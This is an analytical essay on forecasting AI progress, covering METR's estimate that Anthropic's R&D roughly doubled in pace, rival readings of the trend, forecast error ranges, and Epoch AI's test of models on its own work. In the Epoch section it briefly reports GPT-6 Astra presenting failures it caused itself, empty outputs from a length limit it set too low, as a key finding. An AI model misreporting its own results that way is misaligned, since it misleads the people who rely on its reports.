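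In July, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula for the step before this one, from faster coding to more research output:

Y = q_n^β · q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, q_n the amount of code produced, q_o the amount of everything else, and β the share of time spent on coding. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI multiplies code production by five, output rises by a factor of 5^0.4, or about 1.9.

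Direct measurements of AI's effect on developers' speed had also shown modest gains at most. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that in a later experiment some of the same developers were 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

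Against that background, METR's finding in November was a surprise to many, including some of its own staff.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a study of Anthropic from the inside by a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. Over the eleven weeks to 29 October, the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

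The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1, almost no change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's ratio may be higher because its earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

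METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed at the start of the speed-up in late 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to describe which important evidence it had to leave out. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would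 most like to see.

Anthropic's wording shows how much can depend on one number. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, considered it more likely too high than too low, and still called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With a confidence interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below 2.

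### Other readings of the same graph

Mowshowitz accepts METR's result as stated. He grants that the released models alone are consistent with a less dramatic explanation, in which Anthropic made a one-time jump with Mythos, a new and larger class of model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He argues that adding the unreleased models to the graph rules this out. By naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI is then less than a year away.

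When dprkay redrew the graph with other trend lines, a jump at Mythos also fitted well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the old one. With a ten-week delay to give researchers time to put the new model to use, the figure is 1.69. The pace may therefore have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double the old one only recently. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

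The blogger Nostalgebraist, who had also criticised Cotra's compute model, offers a simpler account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024. The record ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have reached the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet.

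METR has since reported a similar jump in OpenAI's pre-training results, and gw (2026) gave a similar reply in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once around March 2026. Clearing such a backlog in a few months looks like acceleration on a chart.

These accounts mostly agree about the past but imply different forecasts for the next three years. If AI assistance caused the speed-up, better assistants should steepen the trend further. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should settle at the new rate. The ECI would gain 42 points in three years at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and 84 at twice that pace.

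METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits Nostalgebraist's account fairly well, since a company that is catching up speeds up more than the field does. The argument that AI is the main cause depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. A forecaster should allow for an upward break in the trend but has little basis for predicting when one will happen.

### How wide a three-year forecast becomes

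Farmer and Lafond's formula estimates a forecast's error range from past changes. The table applies it to METR's 50% time horizon, using the best model at the end of each February.

| February | Longest time horizon | Doublings since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| 2020 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| 2021 | 9 seconds | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 9 seconds | 0 |
| 2023 | 36 seconds | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 4 minutes | 2.7 |
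| 2025 | 1 hour | 3.9 |
| 2026 | 12 hours | 3.6 |

The seven yearly changes average 2.06 doublings, and their standard deviation, K, is 1.57 doublings, or a factor of about three. For solar modules a typical yearly shock was about 15%.

Three more years at the average rate multiply 12 hours by 72, which gives about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, in February 2029. With m = 7 past changes and a lead time τ of 3 years, the formula gives

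expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m) · (m − 1)/(m − 3) = 1.57² · 4.29 · 1.5 ≈ 15.8

The typical error is the square root, about 4 doublings, or a factor of 16. The forecast is therefore 55 to 13,600 hours, with roughly a 70% chance that the true value falls in that range. The low end is about a week and a half of work, not much more than GPT-6 Astra can do now, and the high end is nearly seven working years.

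A hindcast suggests that this range is not absurdly wide. At the end of February 2023, the same method would have forecast 5 minutes for February 2026. The actual figure was 12 hours, about 140 times as long. A forecaster who had waited two more weeks, until GPT-4 came out, would have been too low by a factor of only five.

AI indices break several of the formula's assumptions, and the effects don't all point the same way.

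- The formula assumes that past values stay put. METR's revised tasks lowered the estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version by 1.2 doublings, which is not far short of a typical year's shock.
- It treats measurement error as a lasting shock. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Errors like that don't accumulate from year to year, so the formula makes the range too wide on this account.
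- It assumes independent yearly shocks. Two of the seven changes are zero only because no better model came out in those twelve months, and a few companies using similar methods produce nearly all the records.
- It assumes a constant average rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and it is now nearer 110. At the latest rate the forecast for February 2029 is about 12,000 hours instead of 860.

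The trend is much less certain than the chart's straight line makes it look. Dropping data from the GPT-2 era leaves even fewer changes to estimate from, although those data may only add noise if the recent rate is the right one. With three changes, the penalty for estimating K is infinite, because the formula divides by m − 3, where m is the number of changes. Forecasters could instead use the errors of actual AI forecasts, but too few of those have resolved so far.

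### Naam's comparison with real work

The errors so far concern the index itself. Naam, whose trend line for solar prices had been too cautious, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on how well AI does their internal work. All the figures are for an 80% success rate.

| Extrapolated time horizon | Times OpenAI's internal figure | Times Google's internal figure |
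|---|---|---|
| From the ECI, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the ECI, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which gives internal figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

One of the three replies Naam records is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure to convert into time horizons. The conversion is rough, especially at 80% success, where reasonable changes to METR's own curve can double a horizon. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of 30 or more to explain the gap.

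Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain some of the last row, which compares the best models from any company with OpenAI's and Google's, but not the 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Naam has little Anthropic data because the company has not published any in similar detail. He criticises Anthropic for that and for METR's redactions.

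The remaining reply, and the most serious, is that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody can do more than one request in five, no model will reach 80% success at any length, and the internal horizon will be very short however good the model is. METR's tasks exclude such cases, since people have completed, or could complete, most of them. Measuring how often the companies' own staff succeed on the same requests would show how much this matters.

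If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, a forecaster could keep the slope and move the date later by about 18 months, the time five doublings take at METR's latest pace. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either extrapolation. That is only a few months of data from one company. If the difference in slope persists, though, a forecaster cannot use a fixed delay to convert the index into a date for real work.

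### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October, Epoch AI ran a smaller and more direct check by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get, and had one attempt per task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results on the criteria Epoch AI applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

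Hong and colleagues stress that 65% still counts as failing the task, because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece. In one experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 made one with too much information to be readable.

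The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. If the rounds are comparable, OpenAI's models gained several ECI points in a few weeks but did not improve on Epoch AI's work tasks, while Anthropic's improved on both.

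A dozen or so tasks from one research group are a small sample, and a few lucky attempts could move an average by several points. The result is still evidence against inferring an outcome directly from the ECI, because Epoch AI builds the index and had good reason to expect it to work on its own tasks. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, the kind of work most benchmarks test.

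### Good models that people don't use

A capable model can also have less effect than expected for reasons unrelated to its ability. Companies take time to reorganise, as American factories did when they adopted electric motors, and someone has to check the output. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, while the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise, stays with humans and limits the overall pace. He points to software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but releases have sped up only moderately and the benefit to users is unclear.

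If that is right, an index forecast can be accurate while the outcome forecast is years too early, even if ability is measured correctly. Naam (2026) also makes a sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

But slow adoption is a poor explanation for the two tests above, both of which found work that was not good enough. Epoch AI gave the models accounts, context and a fair trial, and reluctance to use AI is less likely to hold it back at OpenAI and Google than almost anywhere else.

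Hong and colleagues argue that effects could still arrive suddenly, because a model that meets two-thirds of the criteria saves little labour when a person has to find and fix the rest, while one that meets them all can take over the task. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An index could therefore rise for years with little visible effect and then pass one threshold after another, so the lack of an effect today is only weak evidence about the effect in 2029.

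### What still works

Shortening the lead time reduces forecast error most. Based on the same seven yearly changes, a one-year forecast of METR's time horizon is typically off by a factor of four, and a three-year forecast by a factor of 16. The one-year forecast for February 2027 is about 50 hours, with a range of roughly 12 to 200. The 40 hours reported this November is consistent with this forecast.

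Forecasting only the index avoids the step that Naam's and Epoch AI's results weaken most. Such a forecast is useful to people who care about the index for its own sake, including benchmark builders planning harder tests. The forecaster needs to say which version of the tasks and which method will be used to judge it, since both may change before the forecast date.

Several indices that agree are better evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Sarma and colleagues think that estimates of when AI will match humans deserve more weight because expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all shifted to earlier dates. They recommend combining imperfect signals rather than searching for a definitive one. The ECI and the time horizon are not independent enough because both rely on software tasks. Hand-graded work and internal company data are better cross-checks because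 they can disagree, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

An index can also serve as an alarm, which requires no extrapolation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which observations should make them revise their plans. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. A planner who adopts such a trigger needs to keep measuring and have the plan ready, but doesn't need to know whether the index will reach the trigger in 2027 or 2029.
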